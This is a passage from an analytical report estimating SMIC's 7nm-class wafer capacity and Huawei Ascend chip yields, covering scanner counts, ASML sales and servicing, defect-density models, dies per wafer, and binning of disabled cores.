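| M4 to M6 | 80–82 nm | Single exposure, near the limit |
| M7 to M10 | 128 nm | Single exposure |
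| M11 | 148 nm | Single exposure |

The 38 nm pitch of M1 is exactly half of 76 nm, so SMIC has reached the limit of double patterning on that layer. The lowest metal layer has a pitch of 32.5 nm, which is below that limit and needs quadruple patterning. In N+2, the previous process, that layer's pitch was about 40 nm, which double patterning can produce, as it can on TSMC's N6.

The 2023 figure of 60 passes described N+2. Nobody outside SMIC and its partners knows the number for N+3. If it is 66, the 15 machines at 80% availability would make 21,600 wafers a month instead of 23,800. If it is 72, they would make 19,800, or about 1,300 per machine. Because the Kirin 9030 and the Ascend 950 both use N+3, an estimate for late 2026 should use 1,300 to 1,600 wafers per machine a month.

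SMIC could make fewer wafers with N+3 than with N+2 and still produce as many transistors. Ahmad and Wagner found that the basic circuit cells in N+3 are 9.5% shorter than in N+2 and that the gates are 9.5% closer together, which fits about 22% more transistors into the same area. SMIC could therefore need up to a fifth more passes per wafer and still make as many transistors a month.

A further shrink would be harder to justify. Ahmad and Wagner sketched a possible N+4 with a pitch of about 35 nm for M2 and 36 nm for M1. Both layers would need quadruple patterning unless SMIC relaxed the M1 pitch and accepted less flexible wiring. Forecasters who expect SMIC to move to N+4 should lower their figure for wafers per machine again.

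### Etching, deposition and inspection tools

The formula works for any type of tool, and the scarcest type sets the factory's real capacity. Quadruple patterning adds more deposition and etching steps than lithography steps, so a factory with spare scanners may still lose output if it moves to a denser process.

According to CSIS, SMIC's SN2 factory had enough scanners in early 2025 to make about 42,500 wafers a month but made only 20,000. Missing inspection and measurement tools limited its output, and also its yield, because engineers could not find the causes of defects as quickly.

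The tools that SMIC then obtained from SiEn, Pensun and Huawei's factory in Dongguan had reached China legally, according to CSIS's sources. American rules banned sales of some equipment to anyone in China but restricted other types only for certain users and purposes. SiEn and Pensun told their suppliers that they would make only chips less advanced than 14nm and that they had no ties to Huawei. They never used some of the machines. Moving the machines to SN2 would have required new US licences, but that factory was already breaking US rules by making 7nm chips with American equipment.

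If all these tools are now working, the limit at SN2 rises from about 20,000 wafers a month to the 42,500 that its scanners allow, the biggest change to the estimate from any single piece of equipment evidence. There is little confirmation that they are all working, though. According to China Daily (2025), the investment bank Jefferies also described China moving equipment to the firms best able to use it, and said SMIC's production was reaching nearly 50,000 wafers a month in 2025. That figure is so close to the target CSIS had reported in March that the two may share a source. Nikkei's low output figure for February 2026, which TrendForce summarised, suggests that many of the tools were not yet producing wafers.

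Stocks at other companies may be larger. In autumn 2024, SemiAnalysis estimated Huawei's 2024 spending on chipmaking equipment at $7.3 billion, up 27% from 2023, which made it the world's fourth-largest buyer. Huawei had bought almost nothing in 2022. Patel and colleagues repeated the estimate in 2025 and added, without giving the evidence, that more than $30 billion of imported equipment may have been diverted. Japan and the Netherlands often adopted new American export controls about six months late or not at all, and Chinese companies used the gaps to order several years' worth of tools.

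It is hard to estimate wafer capacity from these sums because many tools suit 28nm and 7nm production equally well. In 2023 Patel and colleagues accused SMIC of buying equipment for "28nm" and using it for 7nm. Huawei also bought machines to copy them. The stockpiles are a reason to keep the upper end of the range at 65,000 and to allow for fast growth in 2027, but they don't justify raising the central estimate of 45,000 for 2026.

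### How many scanners China has

If each machine processes 1,300 to 1,600 wafers a month, producing 45,000 wafers a month would take 28 to 34 immersion scanners, and producing 65,000 would take 41 to 49. China has many more. It imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, according to the AI Futures Project. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that more than 300 are now thought to be running in Chinese factories, and that Chinese companies spent over $13 billion on them between 2024 and early 2026.

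Neither source reports how many of these machines can print the finest layers, and most of them do other work, including making SMIC's 28nm chips and memory chips. The machine count therefore can't show that China has 45,000 wafers a month of 7nm-class capacity, but it does show that a shortage of scanners wouldn't explain a much lower figure. There are also enough scanners for CSIS's figure of 85,000 wafers a month at SMIC's two Shanghai factories. That output would require about 54 scanners at 60 passes per wafer, and fewer in practice, because SMIC's 14nm wafers need less multi-patterning.

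ASML is still selling to China, though Heise's *Lithography systems* reported in October 2025 that the company expected its revenue there to collapse in 2026. China's share of ASML's sales was 42% in the third quarter of 2025 (Taipei Times, 2025), and 33% for the whole of 2025 and about 14% in the second quarter of 2026 (Tom's Hardware). Sales to China then rose 109% in a single quarter, according to *Les ventes d’ASML en Chine bondissent de 109 %* (Rochefort, 2026).

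*ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026) reports that ASML now expects China to make up about 20% of its 2026 sales, and that its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, expects new Chinese factories to support demand in 2027 and beyond. *ASML三季度净销售额创单季新高，部分客户就2029至2030年设备采购表达意向* (金融界, 2026) puts ASML's forecast for total sales at €44–45 billion, so China's share would be about €9 billion. That share is falling more steeply than China's purchases because the total includes fast-growing sales of EUV machines, which China can't buy.

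ASML expects to ship about 130 immersion machines worldwide in 2026 and to increase its capacity by 30% in 2027, Tom's Hardware reported. If a third of the 130 went to China and a quarter of those went into 7nm-class lines (both shares are guesses), those lines would gain about 11 machines. That is enough for 14,000 to 17,000 wafers a month, close to the 15,000 that SemiAnalysis forecasts China will add during 2026. But installation takes time, so most machines delivered in the second half of 2026 will add to capacity only in 2027.

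Dutch licensing has done little to reduce these numbers so far. Chinese buyers can still obtain the NXT:1980Di, and TSMC used the original 1980i to bring its 7nm process to more than 100,000 wafers a month. The AI Futures Project says export controls have cut SMIC off from new immersion machines, but Patel and colleagues wrote in 2025 that certain SMIC factories could still receive the 1980 series. Both may be right about different factories, since some rules depend on what a plant makes. In that case, the number of scanners added to 7nm production depends on how many new machines SMIC moves out of its permitted plants, or how many older ones it can free by installing new machines there.

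### Servicing and spare parts

In the formula, purchases affect the number of machines and servicing affects their availability. The MATCH Act would end maintenance, spare parts and software updates for ASML's machines in China.

The loss of capacity would probably be gradual. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese factories already use third-party engineers and grey-market parts to maintain and modify older ASML machines. Critics of the bill told the Dutch press that Chinese companies cut off from ASML might take scanners apart and copy them. A factory can also keep most of its machines running by stripping a few for parts.

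If availability fell from 80% to 60%, a capacity of 45,000 wafers a month would fall to about 33,800. If the factories also dismantled one machine in ten, it would fall to about 30,400. A ban on servicing could cancel a year or more of expansion, even if Chinese factories kept adding other tools.

None of this affects 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in April, and its supporters have since attached it to the annual defence bill. Senator Ruben Gallego has said that it needs changes and may slip into 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). Even if it became law at the start of December 2026, allies would have 150 days to respond, until about the end of April 2027. A forecast for late 2027 should include one case with normal servicing and one without.

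### Chinese-made scanners

Chinese manufacturers have begun producing their own immersion scanners. They plan to ship about five in 2026 and about 20 in 2027 to SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT, according to RANE (2026), which cites the technology news site The Information. The five machines planned for 2026 would add about 8,000 wafers a month if they all matched ASML's, went to 7nm-class lines and started work at once, but none of those conditions is likely to hold.

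The Chinese machine described in most detail comes from Yuliangsheng, a company with links to Huawei, and SMIC was testing it in 2025. Tom's Hardware compares it to the NXT:1950i, which could align one pattern with another to within 2.5 nm and was suitable for 22nm-class chips. The NXT:1950i has the same resolution as the scanners SMIC uses for 7nm, but the cuts in a quadruple-patterned layer need tighter alignment. A slow scanner also adds little capacity, even if it can print fine lines. Bits&Chips, a Dutch trade publication, put productivity ahead of precision in the headline of its article on the Chinese plans.

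Even slow Chinese scanners could help with the easier layers. In the factory with 15 ASML scanners, 80% availability and 60 passes per wafer, moving ten of those passes to Chinese scanners would leave the ASML machines with 50 and raise output from 23,800 to 28,500 wafers a month. Together, the Chinese scanners would have to handle about 495 passes an hour while running. That would take three machines as fast as SMIC's ASML scanners, or about eight that managed 60 passes an hour.

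The AI Futures Project expects Chinese scanners capable of 7nm production to reach large-scale commercial use only in the mid-2030s. One of its methods starts from the 2025 Yuliangsheng prototype, which it considers roughly equal to a 2007 ASML machine. ASML took eight more years to produce the 1980Di, and TSMC began 7nm production with such machines three years later. Adding eight to eleven years to 2025 gives 2033 to 2036. This method relies on the history of one company, and China may move faster because it can study finished ASML machines, hire experienced engineers and spend heavily. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis expects fully Chinese DUV machines by 2030. But Chinese chipmakers have usually preferred imported scanners when they could get them, so domestic scanner makers have little experience with high-volume wafer production.

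ASML's statements are of limited use here because the company wants to keep selling to China. Fouquet said in October 2026 that Chinese scanner makers had made no significant progress and had little motivation, according to Caixin's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026). The same week, ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, warned that the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of competing machines. Orders from SMIC would be better evidence than either, especially repeat orders for a production line. Until such orders appear, Chinese scanners should add nothing to an estimate for 2026, and at most a few thousand wafers a month in 2027.

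## Estimating how many dies are free of defects

Every wafer leaves the factory with some dies that don't work. A stray particle, a gap in a wire or a cut in the wrong place can stop a die from working, and a 7nm-class wafer goes through hundreds of steps that can each introduce such a defect. The catastrophic yield, the share of dies with none of these defects, depends on the defect density (D0) and the die area. Much of the confusion about SMIC's yields comes from people quoting a percentage without the die area.

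### The Poisson model

A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 707 square centimetres. If D0 is 0.14 per square centimetre, it carries about 99 chip-killing defects. The logic die of Huawei's Ascend 910B covers 6.65 square centimetres, or 0.94% of the wafer, so a defect that lands at random has a 99.06% chance of missing any particular die. The die works only if all 99 defects miss it:

0.9906⁹⁹ ≈ 39%

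For a wafer of area W and a die of area A, the same reasoning gives (1 − A/W) to the power of W × D0. When the wafer is much larger than the die, this comes very close to the Poisson model:

**Y = exp(−A × D0)**

The average number of defects per die is A × D0, or 0.93 for the 910B. More than a third of the dies still work because some of the others have two or three defects each.

Under this model, doubling the area of a die squares its yield. A process that yields 80% on one die yields 64% on a die twice as large and 41% on one four times as large. An estimator can therefore convert a yield from one die to another without knowing D0:

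**Y₂ = Y₁^(A₂ ÷ A₁)**

The figure of 0.14 comes from Patel and colleagues, who heard it from contacts in China in September 2023. It described N+2, SMIC's process at the time. They said TSMC's N5 and N6 had about half as many defects, or roughly 0.07.

### What clustering changes

The Poisson model assumes that defects land independently and with the same average density everywhere, but in real factories they cluster. A scratch can ruin one side of a wafer, and a dirty chamber can ruin one batch but not the next. When defects cluster, more of them land on dies that are already defective, so more dies are free of defects than the Poisson model predicts for the same average density.

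Bernard Murphy, an engineer at Bell Labs, dealt with this in 1964 by letting the density vary from place to place and averaging the Poisson yield over that variation. If the density follows a triangular distribution between zero and twice D0, the result is

**Y = [(1 − exp(−A × D0)) ÷ (A × D0)]²**

The negative binomial model uses a gamma distribution instead and adds a parameter, α, for the strength of the clustering:

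**Y = (1 + A × D0 ÷ α)^(−α)**

A small α means that defects cluster strongly, and as α grows the formula approaches the Poisson model. Engineers fit α to maps of their own failed dies, and values of 2 or 3 are common. Nobody outside SMIC knows the right value for its lines. The table gives the yield of three Huawei dies at a D0 of 0.14.

| Logic die | Area, sq mm | Poisson | Murphy | Negative binomial, α = 2 | Negative binomial, α = 1 |
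|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9030 (phones) | 140 | 82% | 82% | 83% | 84% |
| Ascend 950 | 400 | 57% | 59% | 61% | 64% |
| Ascend 910B and 910C | 665 | 39% | 42% | 47% | 52% |

The choice of model hardly changes the estimated yield of the phone chip, but it changes that of the largest die by up to 13 percentage points. A D0 fitted with one model gives the wrong yield when used in another, and Patel and colleagues did not say which model their contacts used. The calculations below use the Poisson model unless otherwise stated.

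All these models treat a die with a single defect as lost, which is too strict for AI chips. An AI die contains many copies of the same core, and the designer can switch off a faulty one and sell the die as a slower product. Memory blocks usually have spare rows to replace faulty ones. A reported yield can therefore count either only the perfect dies or all the dies that a customer would accept.

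### How many dies fit on a wafer

An upper limit based on area alone still counts the rectangles that the wafer's round edge cuts off. The usual approximation subtracts them:

**dies per wafer = πd² ÷ 4S − πd ÷ √(2S)**

Here d is the diameter of the wafer and S the area of the die. The number subtracted is the circumference of the wafer divided by the diagonal of a square die, so the formula assumes that the edge spoils about one die per diagonal. For the 910B's die, with d at 300 mm, it gives

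106.3 − 25.8 ≈ 80

CSIS also estimated about 80 dies per wafer for this chip.

The table applies the formula to the three dies, then multiplies each result by the Poisson yield at defect densities of 0.14, the figure Patel and colleagues heard, and 0.242, which matches a 20% yield on the 910B.

| Logic die | Limit from area alone | With edge correction | Wafer area in whole dies | Defect-free dies, D0 = 0.14 | Defect-free dies, D0 = 0.242 |
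|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9030 | 504 | 448 | 89% | 368 | 319 |
| Ascend 950 | 176 | 143 | 81% | 82 | 54 |
| Ascend 910B and 910C | 106 | 80 | 75% | 32 | 16 |

The formula ignores the wafer's outer rim, where factories cannot print reliable circuits, and the narrow lanes where the saw cuts. If SMIC loses a rim of 3 mm, the counts fall by about 4%, to 430, 137 and 77. A long, thin die also fits less well than a square one of the same area. These errors are small compared with the uncertainty in D0.

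### From a reported yield back to D0

Solving the Poisson model for the defect density gives

**D0 = −ln(Y) ÷ A**

A yield of 20% on a 665 mm² die implies a D0 of 0.242, and 30% implies 0.181. The next table shows the predicted yield of the smaller dies at those densities. Negative binomial figures (α = 2) are in brackets.

| Yield at 665 sq mm | Implied D0 | Yield at 400 sq mm | Yield at 140 sq mm |
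|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.242 (0.372) | 38% (33%) | 71% (63%) |
| 30% | 0.181 (0.248) | 48% (45%) | 78% (73%) |
| 40% | 0.138 (0.175) | 58% (55%) | 82% (79%) |
| 60% | 0.077 (0.088) | 74% (72%) | 90% (89%) |

The same process can therefore have a good yield on phone chips and a poor one on AI chips. In 2023, when SMIC's best-known 7nm product was a phone processor, Patel and colleagues called N+2's yield good. In 2025, Patel and colleagues called the yields of SMIC's 7nm-class processes poor, citing the size of the Ascend die as one reason. Both descriptions fit a D0 of 0.14, which gives a yield of 82% on a phone chip and 39% on an Ascend. Zafar, in *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*, described CSIS's 20% yield as "dismal", but about seven in ten phone chips would still work at the same defect density.

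CSIS also reported a yield of 50–70% for phone chips, which can be used to compare the models. Under the Poisson model, only the top of that range fits a 20% yield on the 910B. A phone-chip yield of 50% would imply a D0 of about 0.5, at which fewer than 4% of 910B dies would work. If defects cluster, a 20% yield on the 910B corresponds to a phone-chip yield of 63% at α = 2 and 54% at α = 1, both within CSIS's range. Defects on SMIC's wafers therefore probably cluster, although CSIS's range is wide enough that this comparison could miss an error in the reported yields.

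For comparison, CSIS estimates defect-free yields for two 7nm chips made by TSMC: about 41.5% for Nvidia's GPU of 2020, the A100, and more than 90% for Apple's A12 phone chip. The A100's die is about 826 mm², so its yield implies a D0 of 0.106. At that density the A12, which measures about 83 mm², should yield 92%, consistent with CSIS's figure of more than 90%. TSMC's D0 was therefore less than half the 0.242 that CSIS's figure implies for SMIC. The yields, 20% for SMIC and 41.5% for the A100, differ by a smaller ratio, partly because Nvidia's die was larger.

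### The reported yields

The lowest yield estimate in circulation, 10%, dates from the weeks after Huawei launched its new phone in 2023. Patel and colleagues called it nonsense. They cited the defect density of 0.14 they had heard and microscope images in which N+2's transistors and lower wiring looked clean and even, but admitted that this evidence was not conclusive.

A 10% yield also looks unlikely because of the defect density it implies. For a phone chip of 140 mm², D0 would be 1.64, nearly 12 times the figure Patel and colleagues had heard. At that density SMIC would get one working 910B die from about 700 wafers. Strong clustering of defects makes the result less extreme, but at α = 2 the yield of the Ascend die is still below 1%. By June 2024 SMIC had been mass-producing the 910B for more than half a year, so if the yield on phone chips was 10% in autumn 2023, it would have had to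 improve extremely fast.

Patel and colleagues sometimes assumed too high a yield themselves. To show what SMIC's capacity might mean, they used a yield of 50% for Nvidia's H100 die, which measures about 814 mm², although their own defect density (D0) implies 32%.

Most later reports put the Ascend's yield at 20%. TrendForce's *Huawei Faces Production Challenges with 20% Yield Rate for AI Chip* (2024) cites the Korean outlet ChosunBiz, which reported a yield of about 20% for the 910B in June 2024 and frequent equipment failures. According to TrendForce, Reuters reported in late 2024 that the 910C's yield was also about 20% and that commercial production generally needs 70%. That benchmark makes little sense for a large AI die. A 70% yield at 665 mm² requires a D0 of 0.054, which is lower than the 0.07 that Patel and colleagues gave for TSMC's mature processes, and Nvidia sold its 7nm GPUs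 very profitably at a yield of about 41.5%.

In February 2025 the Financial Times, citing two people with knowledge of the matter, reported that Huawei had raised the yield of its latest AI chips to "close to 40 per cent", from 20% about a year earlier (quoted in Wccftech). Tsai and Li, in *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable*, identify the chip as the 910C and report that Huawei was aiming for 60%. Meeting that target would take a D0 of 0.077, close to TSMC's level in 2023.

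CSIS contradicted the Financial Times two weeks later, and Fortune (2025) reported both figures. CSIS's industry sources said the true yield was still 20%, or about 16 fully functional dies per wafer. An unknown share of the other dies worked with degraded performance, but Huawei's customers had little interest in them. CSIS suggested the newspaper's sources might have counted these degraded dies too.

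A slightly different version of that explanation is also plausible. CSIS's 20% excludes any die whose defects reduce its performance, so it may already reflect some parametric yield losses. If 40% of the dies worked and half of those missed Huawei's limits for speed or power, both reports would be right. D0 would then be close to 0.14, the figure Patel and colleagues had heard in 2023, and SMIC would have made little progress on defects since then.

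The Financial Times's figure of 40% is easier to reconcile with the other reports than its account of how the yield rose from 20%. If Reuters was right about late 2024, the yield doubled in about three months. If Patel and colleagues were right about 2023, the yield on a 665 mm² die should already have been near 40% before the year in which the Financial Times says it rose from 20%. The reports of 20% may also share unnamed sources, in which case they aren't independent.

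Morgan Stanley's 2025 forecast, which is known only second-hand, used a 30% yield for SMIC's AI processors. That figure is halfway between those in the competing reports and may be only a cautious assumption.

Reports on "5nm" yield are weaker still. A Korean report, copied on the chip industry forum SemiWiki, gave an expected yield of around 30% for SMIC's 5nm process. The copied passage doesn't identify the chip, and the figure means very little without a die size. It implies a D0 of 0.18 on a 665 mm² die, 0.30 on a 400 mm² die and 0.86 on a phone chip. The process would be usable at the low end of that range but could hardly make AI chips at the high end.

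| Date | Source | Product | Reported yield | Basis | Implied D0 (Poisson) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | "Pundits", via Patel and colleagues | N+2, no die named | 10% | None given | 1.64 if 140 sq mm |
| September 2023 | Patel and colleagues | N+2 | "Good" | Hearsay from China | 0.14, as reported |
| June 2024 | ChosunBiz, via TrendForce | Ascend 910B | About 20% | Press report | 0.24 |
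| Late 2024 | Reuters, via TrendForce | Ascend 910C | About 20% | Press report | 0.24 |
| February 2025 | Financial Times, via Wccftech | Ascend 910C | Close to 40% | Two unnamed people | 0.14 |
| March 2025 | CSIS | Ascend 910B | About 20%, fully functional | Unnamed industry sources | 0.24 |
| March 2025 | CSIS | Phone chips | 50–70% | No source given | 0.25–0.50 |
| 2025 | Morgan Stanley, second-hand | AI processors | 30% | Bank forecast | 0.18 |
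| Before 5nm production | Korean report, via SemiWiki | "5nm", no die named | Around 30% expected | Forum copy | 0.18–0.86 |

The reports about the 910C assume that "yield" refers to the die. If a source instead counted finished two-die packages, and Huawei had packaged dies without testing them, a 40% yield would mean that 63% of the dies worked. This reading is unlikely because chipmakers normally test dies before packaging them, but a new report should state which yield it gives.

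For N+2 in early 2025, a D0 between 0.14 and 0.24 is consistent with all the Ascend figures. CSIS explained how it defined yield, but the Financial Times's sources apparently did not, which is a reason to favour the upper half of that range when counting fully functional chips.

### N+3 and the Ascend 950

No published source gives a measured yield for N+3, the process SMIC uses for the Ascend 950. The evidence is indirect, and most of it suggests that N+3 has more defects than N+2. Tom's Hardware reported that Rajesh Krishnamurthy, an analyst at TechInsights, expected "significant yield challenges" because SMIC prints the fine metal lines with multi-patterning. After N+3 had appeared, TrendForce still described N+2 as the most stable and highest-yielding advanced Chinese process.

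The teardown of the Kirin 9030 shows where extra defects might come from. Ahmad and Wagner found that N+3's fins are taller and narrower than those of TSMC's N6. This shape improves control of the current, but fins that are too tall and narrow become fragile and uneven. The trenches for the lowest metal wires also narrow more towards the bottom than those in the layers above. They concluded that N+3 is less mature than N6, though they published no yield percentage with these findings. The Kirin 9030 has almost the same area as the Kirin 9020, which SMIC makes on N+2, so a future report on phone-chip yields would allow a direct comparison of the two processes.

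TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (March 2026) judged N+3 unsuitable for data-centre AI chips because the yield on such large dies would be too low. Two months later, TechInsights wrote that smaller dies combined with advanced packaging could reach reasonable yields and large volumes. The two judgements are compatible if they refer to different die sizes. At a D0 of 0.25, for example, 19% of 665 mm² dies would work, compared with 37% of 400 mm² dies.

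By then Huawei had already chosen the smaller die. According to Epoch AI, the 950PR version of the Ascend 950 was in mass production in the first quarter of 2026. SMIC can therefore make 400 mm² dies on N+3 in volume. This sets only a loose lower limit on yield, because Huawei has no access to a better factory and may accept losses that another company would not.

An unnamed analysis in *Chinese semiconductor thread II*, on the Sino Defence Forum, set a yield of at least 50% on N+3 as the condition for mass-producing the 950. That figure is a requirement rather than a measured yield, and a forum post is a poor source for it. It also demands less of the process than it seems to, since a 50% yield at 400 mm² corresponds to a D0 of 0.173, which would give a yield of 32% on the old 665 mm² die.

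### Why Huawei chose smaller dies

Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably went from 665 mm² dies in the 910C to 400 mm² dies in the 950 because of yield. At the defect density of TSMC's 7nm process in 2020, about half of the larger dies would work. The 950 depends on SMIC much more than the 910C does, and large dies are riskier there.

At a D0 of 0.14, a wafer of 400 mm² dies contains about 82 good ones with a total area of 32,700 mm². A wafer of 665 mm² dies contains about 32 good ones with a total area of 21,000 mm². The smaller die gives 56% more good silicon per wafer. Most of the gain comes from the higher yield, and losing less area at the edge adds about 8%.

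The smaller die helps more when defect density is higher. At a D0 of 0.242 it doubles the good silicon per wafer, while at TSMC's 0.07 it adds only 29%, so Nvidia, which uses TSMC, has much less reason to shrink its dies than Huawei does.

Huawei changed the process and the die size at the same time, so the real gain depends on how much higher the defect density (D0) is on N+3. If N+2 had a D0 of 0.14, N+3 could have a D0 of up to 0.25 before a wafer of Ascend 950 dies yielded less defect-free silicon than a wafer of Ascend 910C dies. N+3 also packs transistors more tightly, so Huawei would still get more working transistors per wafer at defect densities somewhat above 0.25.

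Smaller dies also have drawbacks. Each 950 contains 800 mm² of compute silicon, 60% as much as a 910C, so Huawei needs more packages and more memory connections for the same total compute area. According to Epoch AI, a purported picture of the 950PR shows what appear to be separate input/output dies beside the two compute dies. Those dies need wafers too, though SMIC could make them on an older process.

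### How fast the yield could improve

A new process usually starts with a low yield, which rises as engineers find and remove the causes of defects. Starting yields vary widely. Grunewald and Phenicie cite reported yields of 10–20% for Samsung's first 3nm process after its 2022 launch, and 60–80% for TSMC's a few months later. They add that such figures typically refer to a standard test chip, so they can't be used to forecast the yield of a large AI die.

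TSMC's 7nm family shows roughly how fast D0 falls on a process that already works well. It fell from about 0.106 in 2020, estimated from the yield of Nvidia's GPU, to about 0.07 on N6 in 2023, or 13% a year. N6 uses some EUV layers, which probably helped. The Financial Times reported that SMIC's yield rose from 20% to 40% in about a year, which would require D0 to fall by 43%. A young process can improve that quickly because its largest sources of defects have yet to be removed, but few factories could sustain that pace for long.

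A shortage of inspection tools slowed SMIC's progress on yield until early 2025. Its small volume, less than a fifth of what TSMC's 7nm lines reached, also slowed it because, as CSIS notes, engineers learn from each wafer they process. The tools SMIC obtained in 2025 and its growing capacity should have eased both problems. CSIS expected SMIC's yield to rise well above 20% but not to match TSMC's best 7nm yields, because TSMC used EUV to reach them.

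If N+2's D0 was 0.242 in March 2025 and fell at TSMC's rate of 13% a year, it would be about 0.19 in December 2026, and 28% of 665 mm² dies would work. At the Financial Times's pace, it would be about 0.09, and 55% would work. If D0 started at 0.14 and fell at that same pace, it would reach about 0.05, below TSMC's 2023 level, which is hard to believe without EUV.

N+3 needs a separate figure because a denser process brings new kinds of defects, even when the factory reuses most of its existing steps. A reasonable range for late 2026 is 0.15 to 0.30, with a central value of 0.20. The central value assumes N+3 is now about where N+2 was in early 2025, between the readings of 0.14 and 0.24. The low end assumes most of the lessons from N+2 carried over, and the high end allows for a figure about a quarter higher than CSIS's for N+2.

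| D0 on N+3, late 2026 | Ascend 950 die yield | Defect-free Ascend 950 dies per wafer | Kirin 9030 yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 55% | 78 | 81% |
| 0.20 | 45% | 64 | 76% |
| 0.30 | 30% | 43 | 66% |

A single well-sourced yield for the Kirin 9030 would narrow this range only a little, because phone chips are so small that a few percentage points of yield correspond to a large change in D0. If a source rounded a true yield of 76% to 80%, the implied D0 would drop from 0.20 to 0.16 and the predicted yield of the Ascend 950 would rise from 45% to 53%. A yield for the Ascend 950 itself would be far more useful, provided it was clear whether it included dies with disabled cores.

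## Working dies that miss their limits, and chips lost in packaging

A die with no defects can still be too slow to sell, or use too much power. Small differences in the width of fins and gates make some transistors faster than others, and the faster ones usually leak more current when switched off. The seller decides how much variation to accept, so parametric yield depends on commercial choices as well as the factory. Packaging then ruins some of the dies that pass.

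### How the limits set the yield

Suppose the top speed of a working AI die at a fixed voltage follows a normal distribution, with an average of 1.85 GHz and a standard deviation of 0.10 GHz. The seller requires at least 1.80 GHz, and dies faster than 2.00 GHz leak too much to meet the power limit. The limits are 0.5 standard deviations below the average and 1.5 above it, so the share of dies that pass is

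Φ(1.5) − Φ(−0.5) = 93.3% − 30.9% ≈ 62%

Here Φ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given point. If the seller lowers the required speed to 1.65 GHz, the share of working dies that pass rises to 91% without any improvement at the factory. Customers then get a chip that runs 8% slower. The seller could also raise the voltage so that slow dies meet the original speed, but customers would pay for more electricity and cooling.

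The spread affects how many dies pass as much as the average does. With a standard deviation of 0.15 GHz and the original limits, only 47% would pass.

These invented figures show how much the choice of speed limit can change a headline yield. At a defect density (D0) of 0.14, about 39% of Ascend 910B dies have no defects. Multiplying that share by the two parametric yields gives 24% under the strict speed limit and 36% under the loose one, for the same wafers.

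Many cores on a large AI die share one clock, so the slowest core sets the speed. If each of 24 cores had an independent 98% chance of being fast enough, all 24 would pass on only 62% of dies. Cores on the same die tend to be fast or slow together, so the true share would be between 62% and 98%.

### Grades and disabled cores

Chipmakers test dies and sort them into grades, a practice called binning. They can sell a die as a cheaper version if it is too slow for the best one or has a faulty core switched off.

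Huawei graded the 910B in both ways. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found at least four versions in Huawei's technical documents, with 20 to 25 active cores. *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined*, an article by Tom's Hardware, describes a photograph of the die that appears to show 25 cores, so the 20-core versions have five switched off. The core counts for the 910B3 and 910B4 below follow from CSET's formula for peak performance, which multiplies the number of cores by the clock speed and a constant.

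| Version | Active cores | Cores switched off | Clock speed, GHz | Peak performance in Huawei's documents, TFLOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 910B1, original | 25 | 0 | About 1.84 (implied) | 400 |
| 910B1, revised | 24 | 1 | Not known | Not known |
| 910B2 | 24 | 1 | 1.80 | Not known |
| 910B3 | 20 | 5 | 1.80 (corrected by CSET) | 313 |
| 910B4 | 20 | 5 | 1.65 | 280 |

A separate technical paper, *ENEC* (2026), also gives 24 cores for the 910B2. Nobody has published sales by version, so we can't tell from the documents how many dies ended up in the lower grades.

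CSET suggested two reasons why the 910B had fewer active cores than the first Ascend 910, which had 30 to 32. Huawei might have kept 32 cores on the die and switched off the faulty ones, or it might have designed a smaller die to get more dies from each wafer. The photograph is evidence against both, because it shows a die that has only 25 cores and is 46% larger than the original.

The revised 910B1 is better evidence of a yield problem, because Huawei went from requiring every core to work to allowing one failure. It seems to have done the same with the 910C, probably cutting the top version from 50 cores to 48. Huawei's documents for that version first listed 50 cores and later 24, but the later figure probably covers only one die. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes a package with 24 cores on each of its two dies. CSET instead took the change to mean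 that Huawei had cut the whole chip back to the 910B's specifications.

Giving up one core per die can save many dies. Assume that the 25 cores cover half of the die, that a defect in a core disables only that core, and that a defect anywhere else ruins the die. The Poisson model then gives these yields for the 910B:

| Working cores required | D0 = 0.14 | D0 = 0.242 |
|---|---|---|
| All 25 | 39% | 20% |
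| At least 24 | 58% | 36% |
| At least 20 | 63% | 45% |

Most of the gain comes from the first spare core. At the higher defect density, also counting dies with 24 working cores as good raises the yield from 20% to 36%, an increase equal to most of the gap between the CSIS and Financial Times figures.

The sources for the CSIS figure may instead have used "fully functional" to mean dies that match the standard 24-core product. In that case, a 20% yield implies a D0 of about 0.36, which would make SMIC's process much worse than the simple calculation suggests. Anyone who derives D0 from a yield that already includes dies with disabled cores should not raise the yield estimate again to account for them.

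Disabled cores alone don't show that a factory is bad. Nvidia sold its A100 with 108 of the die's 128 processor blocks active, even though TSMC made that chip on a mature process. *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*, another Tom's Hardware article, says most 910B and 910C chips ship with some computing elements switched off and links this to poor yields.

A cheaper version may also be designed that way rather than made from faulty chips. Huawei lists one version of the Ascend 950DT with 96 GB of memory and another with 144 GB. The 96 GB version probably uses shorter memory stacks by design. Epoch AI considered whether it might be a 144 GB chip with a failed stack, but losing one of four stacks would leave 108 GB and cut the memory bandwidth by a quarter, and Huawei lists the full bandwidth for both versions.

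### Evidence from phones

The available evidence on SMIC's parametric yield comes mostly from phone chips. In 2023 Patel and colleagues wrote that parametric yield was more important than defect density but unknown. They still inferred that it was good, partly because posts on Chinese forums showed little variation between phones with Huawei's Kirin 9000S. Sellers with low parametric yield often loosen their limits, which makes the finished phones vary more. For example, Qualcomm's Snapdragon 8 Gen 1, which Samsung made on a process with poor yield, varied by 10% or more between phones under the same conditions.

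However, strict limits also produce uniform phones. If Huawei had rejected half of its working dies, buyers would have seen only the half that passed. Patel and colleagues also found no rigorous comparison of many phones under the same conditions. Their other evidence, the clean cross-sections of N+2, covers a tiny part of a chip and can't show how speed varies across a wafer or between wafers.

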